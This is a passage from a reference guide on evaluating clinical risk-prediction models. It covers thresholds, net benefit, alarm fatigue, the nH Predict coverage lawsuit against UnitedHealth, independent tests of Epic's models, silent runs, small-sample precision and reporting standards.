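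| Response to a high score | Cost per patient | Missed visits prevented | Worthwhile above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | $0.05 | 1 in 10 | 0.25% |
| Phone call | $4 | 1 in 5 | 10% |
| Free ride | $30 | 1 in 2 | 30% |

The last column is the cost divided by the expected gain from preventing a missed visit. For the ride, that is $30 / (0.5 × $200), or 30%. A clinic would text everybody, so it needs no model for that, but the ride makes sense only for patients at high risk. A real clinic would have to measure the effects, since a ride does nothing for someone who forgot the date. When the model is wrong about a patient, the clinic wastes a call or a fare, but the patient doesn't wait longer. This matters a great deal because models such as Epic's predict missed appointments poorly.

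### Net benefit

The risk at which an action becomes worthwhile, p, also makes it possible to weigh true alarms against false ones. Net benefit does this for a group of n patients with TP true positives and FP false positives:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

The last term comes from p, the risk at which a bedside check is just worthwhile. A nurse who sets p at 10% accepts nine needless checks for each patient found with sepsis, so a false alarm counts one ninth (0.10/0.90) as much as a true one.

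The invented ward from the start of this reference had 18 true and 58 false alarms per 1,000 stays.

At p = 10%: 0.018 − 0.058 × 1/9 ≈ 0.012

At p = 25%: 0.018 − 0.058 × 1/3 ≈ −0.001

At a threshold of 10%, which might suit a nurse's visit, the 76 alerts are as good as finding 12 patients with sepsis per 1,000 stays without any false alarms. At 25%, which might suit starting strong antibiotics because they have side effects, the same alerts are slightly worse than having none. The alerts would therefore be worth having if they sent a nurse to the bedside, but would do slight harm if they triggered antibiotics automatically.

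Net benefit turns negative once the risk at which acting is worthwhile exceeds 23.7%, the ward's PPV (18/76). In general, net benefit is positive only when the share of flagged patients who have the outcome exceeds the risk at which acting is worthwhile. A hospital that wants to start antibiotics only at a risk of at least 25% should therefore raise the alert level instead of abandoning the model. If the model is well calibrated, alerting only above a predicted risk of 25% makes net benefit positive again.

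A hospital should also compare the model with checking every patient. At p = 10%, checking all 1,000 patients has a net benefit of 0.030 − 0.970 × 1/9, or about −0.078, which is far worse than the model. But if a check is so little burden that p is below about 1.3%, checking everyone is better than using the model, because it also reaches the 12 patients the model misses.

Net benefit counts every true alarm in full, even one that changes nothing. In the first Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, 660 of the 843 correctly flagged patients received timely antibiotics anyway. If the same proportion applied on the invented ward, only about 4 of the 18 true alarms would be for patients treated late. Counting the other 14 as needless gives a net benefit of 0.004 − 0.072 × 1/9, or −0.004, at p = 10%, so an alert that looked useful would take more effort than it was worth.

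The formula also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. A clinic could calculate a positive net benefit for overbooking even if the same group of patients did most of the waiting.

### Alarms and the staff who answer them

In practice, staffing often determines the threshold. Suppose the ward's nurses have time for 40 extra checks per 1,000 stays, but the model produces 76 alerts. If they answer whichever 40 they can get to, they will reach nine or ten of the 18 septic patients the model flagged. If the hospital instead raises the threshold until only 40 alerts remain, 13 of those might be for septic patients. The nurses would then find more septic patients, even though the model's sensitivity would fall from 60% to 43%.

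An evaluation that assumes staff respond to every alert would favour the lower threshold, because its net benefit at p = 10% is 0.012, compared with 0.010 for the higher threshold. Before comparing thresholds, the hospital therefore needs to know how many alerts its staff can answer. It cannot simply copy another hospital's threshold, because the same score can mean different things at different sites, as it did with Epic's sepsis model.

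Staffing also changes between day and night. A hospital can keep the workload steady by giving a nurse the ten highest-scoring patients on each shift. But the eleventh patient on a bad night may be sicker than the first on a quiet night, so the nurse needs a way to call for help.

When most alarms are false, staff may respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. This reaction is understandable. At Michigan, about seven in eight alerts from the first Epic sepsis model were for patients who did not have sepsis.

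Alarm fatigue can make a more sensitive alert less effective. If nurses on the invented ward answer 90% of the 76 alerts, they reach about 16 septic patients. Suppose the hospital then lowers the threshold to catch more cases, which produces 150 alerts, 23 of them true. If the nurses now answer only 60%, they reach about 14 septic patients. The lower threshold helps only if they answer more than about 70%. Measures of the model's accuracy don't include staff response, but the hospital can record how often and how quickly staff respond.

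Many unnecessary alarms are repeats. A model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes can raise 24 alarms in six hours for a patient who stays above the threshold. Hospitals can prevent these repeats by blocking further alarms for a set time after the first. This makes the workload manageable, but it can hide a patient who is getting worse. Suppose a frail patient's score just crosses the threshold at 8 am, and a nurse finds nothing wrong. By 8 pm an infection has taken hold and the score has doubled, but the software is still blocking alarms for that patient. An evaluation that counts one result per stay would record the 8 am alarm as a correct warning, 12 hours ahead.

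After someone dismisses an alert, a safer rule allows a new one if the score rises by a set amount, and ends the silence when a new shift begins. The hospital should also decide whether one person's dismissal silences the alert for everyone. If the software logs the alerts it blocked, staff can check how many came before a patient deteriorated.

### Days of care as a plan and as a limit

An insurer can also attach very different actions to a score. Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage plans run by private insurers. After a hospital stay, some need weeks of daily care in a skilled nursing facility. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages this care for UnitedHealth's plans and for other insurers. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in the facility.

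UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how staff use the estimate. Care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, use it to prepare for the patient's return home, for instance by arranging home care and safety devices. They also use it to help decide when to review whether the plan should keep paying. A coordinator can approve more days, but only physicians, whom the company calls medical directors, can refuse them. The company says they do so without relying on nH Predict.

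Even on this account, a short estimate could affect coverage. If the software expects a patient to leave after two weeks, the patient may face a review in the second week, while a similar patient with a longer estimate faces one later. The coordinator can set a different date, but an earlier review gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying.

Families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict to cut off payment against the advice of patients' doctors, and that it knew the model had a 90% error rate, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until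 he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers.

According to the newsletter, the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It is not an error rate in the usual sense, because it does not compare predicted with necessary days of care. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which would provide very little evidence about the other 9,980. Patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, but many with good cases may also give up.

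A spokesperson for naviHealth told CBS News that the tool is a guide to inform providers about the care a patient may need, and that the lawsuit has no merit. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that it did not cover the services Lokken received after the denial but denies the central allegations.

The reports about staff targets are more troubling than the 90% figure. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers wanted clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. The newsletter adds that this was a 2023 target and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator who allowed one long stay would have had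 to offset it with shorter ones.

No estimate is accurate enough to justify such a target. If the software correctly predicts the median stay of similar patients, half of them will need to stay longer. If patients leave when payment stops on the predicted day, their recorded stays will match the prediction. Stricter enforcement would therefore make the tool appear more accurate, as in the example of a hypothetical hospital that withheld treatment from patients with a poor forecast.

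### What independent records show, and where the case stands

Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed, but these were denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, not decisions about the days of care that nH Predict estimates. The figure comes from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a review by the US health department's inspector general of admission requests in June 2024. naviHealth handled half of the requests to 19 insurers and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that reviewed requests themselves. Across all the insurers, patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials, far more than the 0.2% in the lawsuit.

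The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed. But UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission decisions in May 2023, a year before the period the inspector general examined. If so, these figures are evidence about naviHealth's reviews, not its software.

The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), issued in the lawsuit, cites a Senate investigation from October 2024. The investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth adopted the contractor and the tool together, this comparison cannot separate their effects either. The harm that the lawsuit attributes to nH Predict therefore remains alleged.

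In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and its duty of good faith to proceed. These depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The March 2026 order required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its makers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but not the tool's source code or data. The order did not resolve whether the tool had decided coverage.

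One of the plaintiffs' theories of damages in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) is that members would not have paid as much for their plans had they known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. UnitedHealth wanted to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from revising prices a company has filed with a regulator. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the company to add this defence on 1 September 2026 and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

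When UnitedHealth filed its answer on 4 September, the court had not certified a class, so the case did not yet cover other members. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting certification and a target of December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may change because the September order told both sides to propose new ones. The remaining claims concern who made the decisions, so the court could rule on them without establishing whether the estimates were accurate or whether patients left care too early.

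### Whether a clinician will catch the error

UnitedHealth says that clinicians make the decision and nH Predict only informs them. It said the same of the cost-based score for extra care, but doctors' judgement corrected very little in that case.

The admission denials are another reason for doubt. UnitedHealth says physicians made all of them without nH Predict, yet insurers reversed nearly all those that patients appealed. Some appeals may have succeeded because they included new information, and the denials that patients didn't appeal may have been sounder. Still, a physician's approval did not prevent a large number of denials that insurers later reversed.

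Reviewers also need enough time to read the patient's record. CBS News cites a ProPublica investigation that found doctors at another insurer, Cigna, rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months through a partly automated process. According to the HEALTH CARE un-covered article, a lawsuit against Cigna alleges that they did so in batches, at about one claim a second, which would be too fast for any doctor to read a record.

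Clinicians can correct only the errors they notice. On the invented ward, a nurse who examines a flagged patient may recognise a false alarm, but the 12 septic patients the model missed trigger no alert that staff could question. If staff come to find the absence of an alert reassuring, they may identify fewer of these patients than they did before the hospital had the model.

An experiment can measure how well doctors resist bad advice only if some of the advice they receive is wrong. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a Japanese trial from 2021 in which 22 physicians read 16 written cases. Half of the physicians also saw an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses, and in eight of the cases the list left out the correct one. Comparing the two groups on those eight cases isolates the effect of wrong advice. An average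 over all 16 could hide that effect, because help from the good lists could cancel out harm from the bad ones. With 11 physicians in each group, however, the trial could reliably detect only large effects.

More recent work has tested advice from large language models. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) examined whether physicians changed their decisions after AI advice. An earlier preprint by the same team, *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (2023), describes a design in which 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman. The physicians answered questions about risk and treatment, saw advice from GPT-4, and could then revise their answers.

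This sequence makes each physician form an opinion before seeing the advice. On a ward, the score is often on the screen before the doctor meets the patient, so physicians probably judge more independently in the experiment than in practice. Both designs also used diagnostic or treatment advice rather than a risk score, and watching a video or reading a case is not like working a busy shift.

A hospital can adapt both designs to its own score. It can give staff invented cases with deliberately wrong scores and count how often staff follow those scores. For a sample of real patients, it can ask clinicians to write down their own risk estimate before they see the model's. If staff adopt wrong scores about as readily as right ones, the hospital should not count their review as a safeguard.

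Good judgement is of little use if staff are penalised for disagreeing with the score. The reported 1% target would have penalised coordinators for granting extra days, which only they or a physician could approve. The March 2026 order treats such pressure as relevant by requiring UnitedHealth to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators.

Hospitals can accidentally create a milder version of the same pressure. If the software requires doctors to explain in writing why they overrode a score but not why they followed it, a tired doctor has an incentive to follow it. After a death, an override is also easy to find in the record and hard to defend, while a doctor who agreed with the score may face no questions. Managers can reduce this imbalance by reviewing samples of both kinds of decision and by never setting a target for how often staff agree with the model.

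### What to write down before launch

Before a score goes live, the hospital should be able to fill in a page like the one below. The entries for the two invented examples show how much detail staff need.

| | Sepsis alert | Missed-appointment score |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Bedside check and a repeat set of vital signs, but no automatic antibiotics | Phone call two days before, with the offer of a ride |
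| Who acts, and how soon | The ward's charge nurse, within 30 minutes | A named scheduler, by noon |
| Threshold, and the reason for it | The level that gives 40 alerts per 1,000 stays, because nurses can do 40 checks | 10% for the call and 30% for the ride, from their costs and effects |
| Who may override | The nurse or any doctor, in either direction and without penalty | The scheduler, or the patient by declining |
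| Repeat alerts | Silent until the score rises by a set amount or the shift changes | One call per appointment |
| Patients below the threshold | Usual rounds continue, and any nurse can request the same check | Everyone gets a text and can ask for a ride |
| Uses that need a new decision | Moving patients to intensive care | Overbooking |

The person named in the second row should agree to the task before launch, and someone should cover it on nights and holidays. An override "in either direction" lets staff also act on a patient with a low score, so they need a way to request the action without an alert.

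The last row helps prevent a gradual change of purpose. A clinic that bought a score for reminders could use the same score to overbook those patients, and the model's accuracy would not change. Writing down the permitted uses means that, before overbooking starts, someone has to consider which patients would have to wait.

The entry for patients below the threshold deserves the most care, since these patients usually far outnumber the rest. In the example, with 40 alerts per 1,000 stays, 960 patients get no alert, and 17 of them have sepsis. If the hospital plans to save money by checking the 960 less often, a low score also triggers an action, which needs its own threshold and an estimate of how many of the 17 the staff would find too late.

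## Testing a model before it affects care

The plan for the sepsis alert assumed that 40 alerts per 1,000 stays would include 13 patients with sepsis. The actual number depends on which patients a hospital treats, how its staff keep records and how common sepsis is there. Each hospital therefore has to measure it before the alert goes live, even though local testing takes months and vendors supply their own accuracy figures.

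### What vendors report and what hospitals find

Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, compared Epic's figures with those of independent studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The table gives the AUROC for each model.

| Model | Epic's figure | Average of independent studies | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|---|
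| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's figure for deterioration held up well, its figure for readmission was only slightly too high, and the other three were much too high. For the first four models, Epic had relied on one to three sites each. The independent averages may also be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish poor results and the review left out papers that gave no AUROC.

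The last column matters more to a hospital than the average does. According to the Northwell review, chance explains at most 7% of the variation between sites. Some of the rest comes from unusual patients, such as the 467 people receiving antibiotics outside hospital, for whom the readmission model scored 0.51. But results also differed between ordinary hospitals. Epic's own guidance recommends local validation and customisation, a spokesperson told TechTarget.

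The sepsis row covers nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 encounters between 2020 and 2022. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. Nine hospitals are too few to show which of these differences explains the lower AUROC, but the pattern is awkward for buyers because the model ranked patients worst at the hospitals with the most sepsis.

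*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a children's sepsis alert at two emergency departments and also found lower accuracy than the vendor had reported. The researchers counted alerts at the threshold and time at which staff would see them. Sepsis occurred in 1,114 of the 331,061 visits after launch (0.34%). At that rate, even a model with a specificity of 99% would raise about 3,300 false alarms across those visits. Children still received their first intravenous fluids 17 minutes sooner on average than before the launch, so a model can be useful even if it falls short of its advertised accuracy.

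A model can also work well outside the hospital where it was built. Duke Health built Sepsis Watch for its own emergency department, and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) acknowledged that nobody had shown it would work elsewhere. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four sites. Some of the researchers had also worked on the original model. Most alerts would probably be false, since the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.18 to 0.25. But the model was still good at ranking patients by risk at the new sites. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis research, calls such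 results uncommon.

### Six tests, in order

A hospital offered a new score cannot tell in advance whether it will behave like Sepsis Watch or like the first Epic sepsis model. The tests below are ordered to save work. The first four need only past records or invented patients, so a hospital can run them before it signs a contract. Recalibration comes later because, if the score predicts the wrong target, recalibrating it would only improve the estimates of that target. The silent run comes last because it takes longest.

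| Test | Data needed | A failing result | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare who is selected under alternative targets | A year of past scores and each candidate outcome | The lists differ greatly, or one group is sicker at the same score | Change the target, or use the score only for what it predicts |
| Count only predictions made before clinicians acted | Every score and every relevant order, with times | Accuracy falls much more than in a simple model without orders | Have the vendor remove the inputs that reveal suspicion, or don't use the score as an early warning |
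| Compare by record completeness and patient group | Visits in the past year, group, and an outcome that doesn't depend on access to care | More patients in one group fall ill than the score predicts | Collect the missing facts, or assess that group by other means |
| Vary the inputs one at a time | A working copy of the score and some invented patients | A serious illness lowers the risk and no clinician can explain why | Correct the model, or rule out the decisions it would distort |
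| Recalibrate and set the threshold | Recent local outcomes, and the number of alerts staff can answer | Predicted and observed risks differ, or no threshold is both useful and manageable | Adjust the estimates, retrain the model or stop |
| Run silently and compare with what clinicians knew | A live data feed, stored scores, and clinicians' own judgements | Accuracy drops on live data, or the alerts name patients whom staff already suspected | Repair the fault and run again, or abandon the score |

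### Tests on past records and invented patients

Comparing targets comes first because every other test assumes the outcome was chosen correctly. This comparison would have caught the error in the care management score that predicted cost instead of illness. Suppose a programme has 300 places, and 180 patients make the list whether they are ranked by predicted cost or by predicted illness. Another 120 appear only on the cost list, and 120 only on the illness list. Two clinicians can read 30 records from each of these two groups, without knowing which list a patient came from, and judge which patients the programme is meant for. Their judgments are easier to act on than a general argument about targets.

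The check on timing showed that the first Epic sepsis model relied on doctors' suspicion of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues first had analysts and engineers confirm by hand that the data captured the orders correctly, then tested each kind of order separately. When they kept only predictions made before the first blood culture order, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. When they used intravenous fluid orders instead, it fell only to 0.61. Only 29% of septic patients had an order for fluids, compared with 72% for cultures, so a tester who used fluids alone would have excluded few predictions and missed the problem.

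The same check works for other scores once someone identifies the clinician's first action. For a deterioration score, that might be calling the rapid response team, and for an end-of-life score, referring the patient to palliative care. The check is impossible if the software overwrites each score with the next one, so a hospital should ask for software that stores every score before buying it.

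The main reason to compare performance by record completeness is that some patients, such as those who get their care elsewhere, have thin records. The tester should check calibration as well as AUROC. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.80 both for English speakers and for patients who need an interpreter, and predicts an average risk of 5% in each group. If 5% of the English speakers deteriorate but 10% of the patients who need an interpreter do, the score understates the risk of patients who need an interpreter by about half. If the alarm is set at 8%, they would trigger it only at a true risk of about 16%. Most studies in the Northwell review did not report calibration, so published tests are little help in assessing it.

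Departments also count as groups when testing a model. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 37.7% did in its intensive care unit. Some of that gap may be due to differences in patient numbers, since smaller samples produce fewer significant results. But creatinine and the white cell count, which doctors commonly use to identify sepsis, did not distinguish septic patients from others in some departments. Scores with fixed rules were less accurate there, while the accuracy of machine learning models varied less.

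Hospitals can test any score by varying its inputs, as with the pneumonia model and the liver ranking. Before seeing each result, clinicians should write down whether they expect the score to rise or fall. They should also try values that a tired person might enter by mistake, such as a temperature of 101 in a field that expects degrees Celsius. The software should reject that value. If it returns a high score without a warning, the hospital has found a fault that accuracy figures would not show.

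### Recalibrating and choosing the threshold locally

Suppose the model's estimates for last year's patients average 6%, but only 3% had sepsis. Statisticians usually correct this on the scale of log-odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The number a moves every estimate up or down, and b makes the estimates more or less extreme. A program finds the values of a and b that best fit the hospital's own outcomes. If b is 1 and a halves everyone's odds, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) moves to odds of 1 to 18, or 5.3%. A patient at 40% (2 to 3) moves to 1 to 3, or 25%. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. If the score is not a probability, the hospital can instead record how many patients in each band of the score had the outcome.

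Recalibration cannot correct a model that ranks patients badly, and it cannot convert a patient's risk under past treatment into their risk without treatment. A model that ranks badly needs retraining, which takes far more data than recalibration. According to the Northwell review, Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for its second sepsis model. A hospital with 4,000 stays and 12,000 emergency visits a year would need more than two years to collect them.

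The hospital then chooses a threshold based on its staffing and the harm of unnecessary action. Copying a threshold from elsewhere is risky even when the model is the same. At a threshold of 45, Epic's end-of-life score flagged 63% of the patients with metastatic cancer who died within a year, but only 23% of the people aged 65 and over in the community who died. Its PPV was 38% in the cancer patients and 22% in the community group. The tester should set the threshold using data from one period and check it on a later one, because a threshold chosen for its performance on one set of patients usually does slightly worse on the next.

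All this testing should happen before staff see any alerts, to avoid the feedback loop that *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes as a problem for updating Sepsis Watch.

### The silent run

In a silent run, the model scores current patients from live data, and the software stores the scores without showing them to clinicians. This can reveal problems that tests on past records miss. For instance, a record may list a blood test at 2 pm, when a nurse took the sample, although the result arrived at 3:10 pm. A test on past records would let the model use that result 70 minutes before it was available.

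*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that used images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent run, which is no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages had shifted, the share of obstructions on each side had changed, and the images now came in a different format. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets. Scores based on patient records are similarly vulnerable to changes in a laboratory's units or a department's forms.

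Researchers have no agreed way to conduct a silent run. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025, and researchers differed widely in what they called the method and why they used it. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that the lack of guidance is concerning because models can be unpredictable in practice.

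The silent run at Mass General Brigham is a good template in the meantime. Dutta and colleagues calculated a minimum sample size, kept the model unchanged for five and a half months and stored every score. They tracked accuracy weekly to detect drift and checked their automated definitions of sepsis against 35 randomly chosen patient records. A hospital that copies this last step should check more records and include many with sepsis. If 3% of encounters involve sepsis, a random sample of 35 would include about one case.

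*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) lists other things to record, including delays, missing data and how often the model is used on a kind of patient it was not built for. Hospital staff can count these without waiting for patient outcomes, so the counts can reveal a fault within days.

The final comparison is between the model's flags and what clinicians already knew. Orders in the record show roughly when clinicians became concerned, but a nurse may worry about a patient for hours before anyone orders a test. A more direct method is to ask the charge nurse on each shift to list the patients who seem most at risk. Suppose 40 patients develop sepsis during the run. The nurses listed 26 of them in time, and the model flagged 24, including 20 the nurses had listed. The model's sensitivity is 60%, but it would have added only four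 patients to the nurses' 26. Whether finding those four justifies using the model depends on how many needless checks its false alarms would cause. Making the list may make nurses more attentive, so this method could slightly understate what the model would add on an ordinary shift.

A silent run still needs permission. In the US, it typically qualifies for a faster ethics review, but the reviewers must decide whether the software counts as a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026). The hospital should also decide beforehand what to do if someone checking the stored scores notices a patient who seems to be in immediate danger. The humane choice is to tell the ward and record the exception. Clinicians otherwise never see the scores, so a silent run cannot show how they would respond to an alert or whether patients would do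 better.

### How few cases a small hospital has

A test's precision depends mostly on how many patients have the outcome. Suppose a small hospital has 4,000 stays a year, 2% of them involve sepsis, and 15% of its patients are Black. The model catches about 60% of cases and has an AUROC of 0.80. The table shows the 95% confidence intervals for these results.

| Patients in the test | Stays | Sepsis cases | Interval for sensitivity | Interval for AUROC |
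|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients, three months | 150 | 3 | 21–94% | 0.50–1.00 |
| Black patients, one year | 600 | 12 | 32–81% | 0.65–0.95 |
| All patients, three months | 1,000 | 20 | 39–78% | 0.68–0.92 |
| All patients, one year | 4,000 | 80 | 49–70% | 0.74–0.86 |
| All patients, five years | 20,000 | 400 | 55–65% | 0.77–0.83 |

A three-month run of 1,000 stays sounds substantial, but it cannot distinguish a model that misses most cases from one that catches three-quarters of them. For a margin of 5 percentage points either way, the hospital needs about this many cases:

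(1.96 / 0.05)² × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 369

At 80 cases a year, that takes more than four and a half years. Comparisons between groups are even weaker. If 12 of the 80 patients with sepsis are Black, sensitivity would have to differ by about 30 percentage points between them and the other 68 before the difference could be distinguished from chance. A report of "no significant difference" from such a hospital would therefore be almost no evidence that the score is fair.

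Larger hospital systems face the same limit at their smaller sites. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, which are small and usually rural, had 31 sepsis cases in 11,215 encounters under one definition. The interval for the model's AUROC there ran from 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.81 to 0.83 at the academic hospitals, which had 2,427 cases. A narrow interval can also mislead. Among 1,397 women admitted from obstetrics, one had sepsis under the same definition, and Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.04 with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05. They calculated their intervals by resampling their own patients. Resampling can repeat or drop the one septic woman, but it cannot show how the model would have ranked a different one.

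A small hospital can extend its test by scoring several years of past records, if the vendor's software allows it, or by pooling results with similar hospitals. Some questions, such as how often alerts will occur, require far fewer patients. If 76 of 1,000 stays trigger an alert, the true rate is probably between 60 and 92 per 1,000, which is precise enough to plan staffing.

### External or local validation

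Researchers disagree about how much of this work each hospital should do. Some rely mainly on external validation, in which independent teams test a model at many hospitals and publish the results. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* argues that such studies show how well a model generalises and help hospitals adopt it safely. These studies have enough cases to compare groups of patients, and they can reveal why a model fails in some places. They also save hundreds of hospitals from having to repeat the same analysis, which is often done badly.

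The other camp wants every hospital to test the model on its own patients and to repeat the test as conditions change. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence of performance, fairness and safety as a major gap. The nine-hospital study supports this camp, because the hospital with an AUROC of 0.54 could not have predicted that result from an excellent external one.

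Much of the dispute is about whether a hospital can predict how well a model will perform there from facts it already knows. Sepsis rates explain only part of the variation between hospitals, so a hospital can't reliably read its own result off a published curve. Two of the nine hospitals had similar sepsis rates of 6.5% and 7.2%, but AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.69.

The number of local cases matters as well, and a calculation shows how. Across the nine hospitals, the AUROC averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Suppose a tenth hospital tests the same model and gets 0.80. The usual way to combine the two is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

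weight = 1 / (standard error)²

With 20 cases, the local result has a standard error of 0.06, so the published results get about 43% of the weight and the best estimate is 0.74. With 400 cases, the standard error is 0.013, the published results get about 4% of the weight, and the estimate is 0.79. A large hospital can therefore rely almost entirely on its own data, while a small one that ignores external studies loses nearly half of its evidence. The calculation assumes that the tenth hospital resembles the other nine, so it would not apply to a children's hospital, for example.

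Multicentre studies are better than local tests at exposing a wrong target, inputs that reveal what clinicians already suspect, or bias against a small group, because these faults usually appear wherever the model is used. Thresholds, calibration and data feeds are specific to each hospital, so only a local test can check them. Many researchers recommend both kinds of test, as does the multicentre study of Epic's second sepsis model.

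### What a hospital without data scientists can do

A hospital with no statisticians can carry out useful parts of the plan. It can ask the vendor what the score was built to predict, and request the results of each published test and an export of past scores with their times. It can treat a refusal as a reason to consider another vendor. Two clinicians can test the score on invented patients in an afternoon. Staff can calculate sensitivity and PPV from a spreadsheet with one row per stay, showing the highest score before the first relevant order and whether the patient had the outcome.

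A hospital can also learn a lot by reading charts from a silent run. If a doctor reviews 100 flagged stays and finds sepsis in 24, the PPV is probably between 17% and 33%. At ten minutes a chart, this takes about 17 hours. The doctor should also read the records of patients who went to intensive care unexpectedly without an alert, because cases the model missed won't be among the flagged stays.

Comparing patient groups is the hardest part for a small hospital to do alone, because it has too few cases as well as too little expertise. A regional network or a university hospital could run one analysis for many small hospitals and report each one's results separately. If no partner is available and the published studies come from very different hospitals, it may be sensible not to use the score and to keep the current method of finding sick patients, since the staff at least know that method's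 faults.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Three documents set expectations for published studies of clinical models. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. The items include the outcome and the reason for choosing it, the time horizon, the sample size, the handling of missing data, the threshold, and performance with confidence intervals in important groups. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge such a study, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. DECIDE-AI (2022) applies to small early studies in which clinicians use a system with real patients. It covers usability, errors, safety and how often users followed the system's advice.

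TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI and DECIDE-AI are not test plans. A team can satisfy TRIPOD+AI by stating clearly that its model predicts cost, without comparing cost with any other target. PROBAST+AI includes questions about whether the predictors would be available when the model is used and whether the outcome was defined without them. Those questions partly address the problem of predictors that reveal what clinicians already suspect, but they do not require anyone to recalculate accuracy using only predictions made before treatment. The standards cover patient groups, calibration and thresholds reasonably well. They also cover how researchers handled missing values, but not whether the model performs poorly for patients with little recorded data. They do not require clinicians to review how the score changes when one input changes. None of them explains how to conduct a silent run, since DECIDE-AI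 applies only after one would normally have ended and the other two give no guidance on it.

Many studies also omit items on the checklists. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection in intensive care* (2026) found that machine learning models had AUROCs of about 0.81 to 0.99, but that studies inconsistently reported positive predictive value, false alerts and sensitivity at a fixed threshold.

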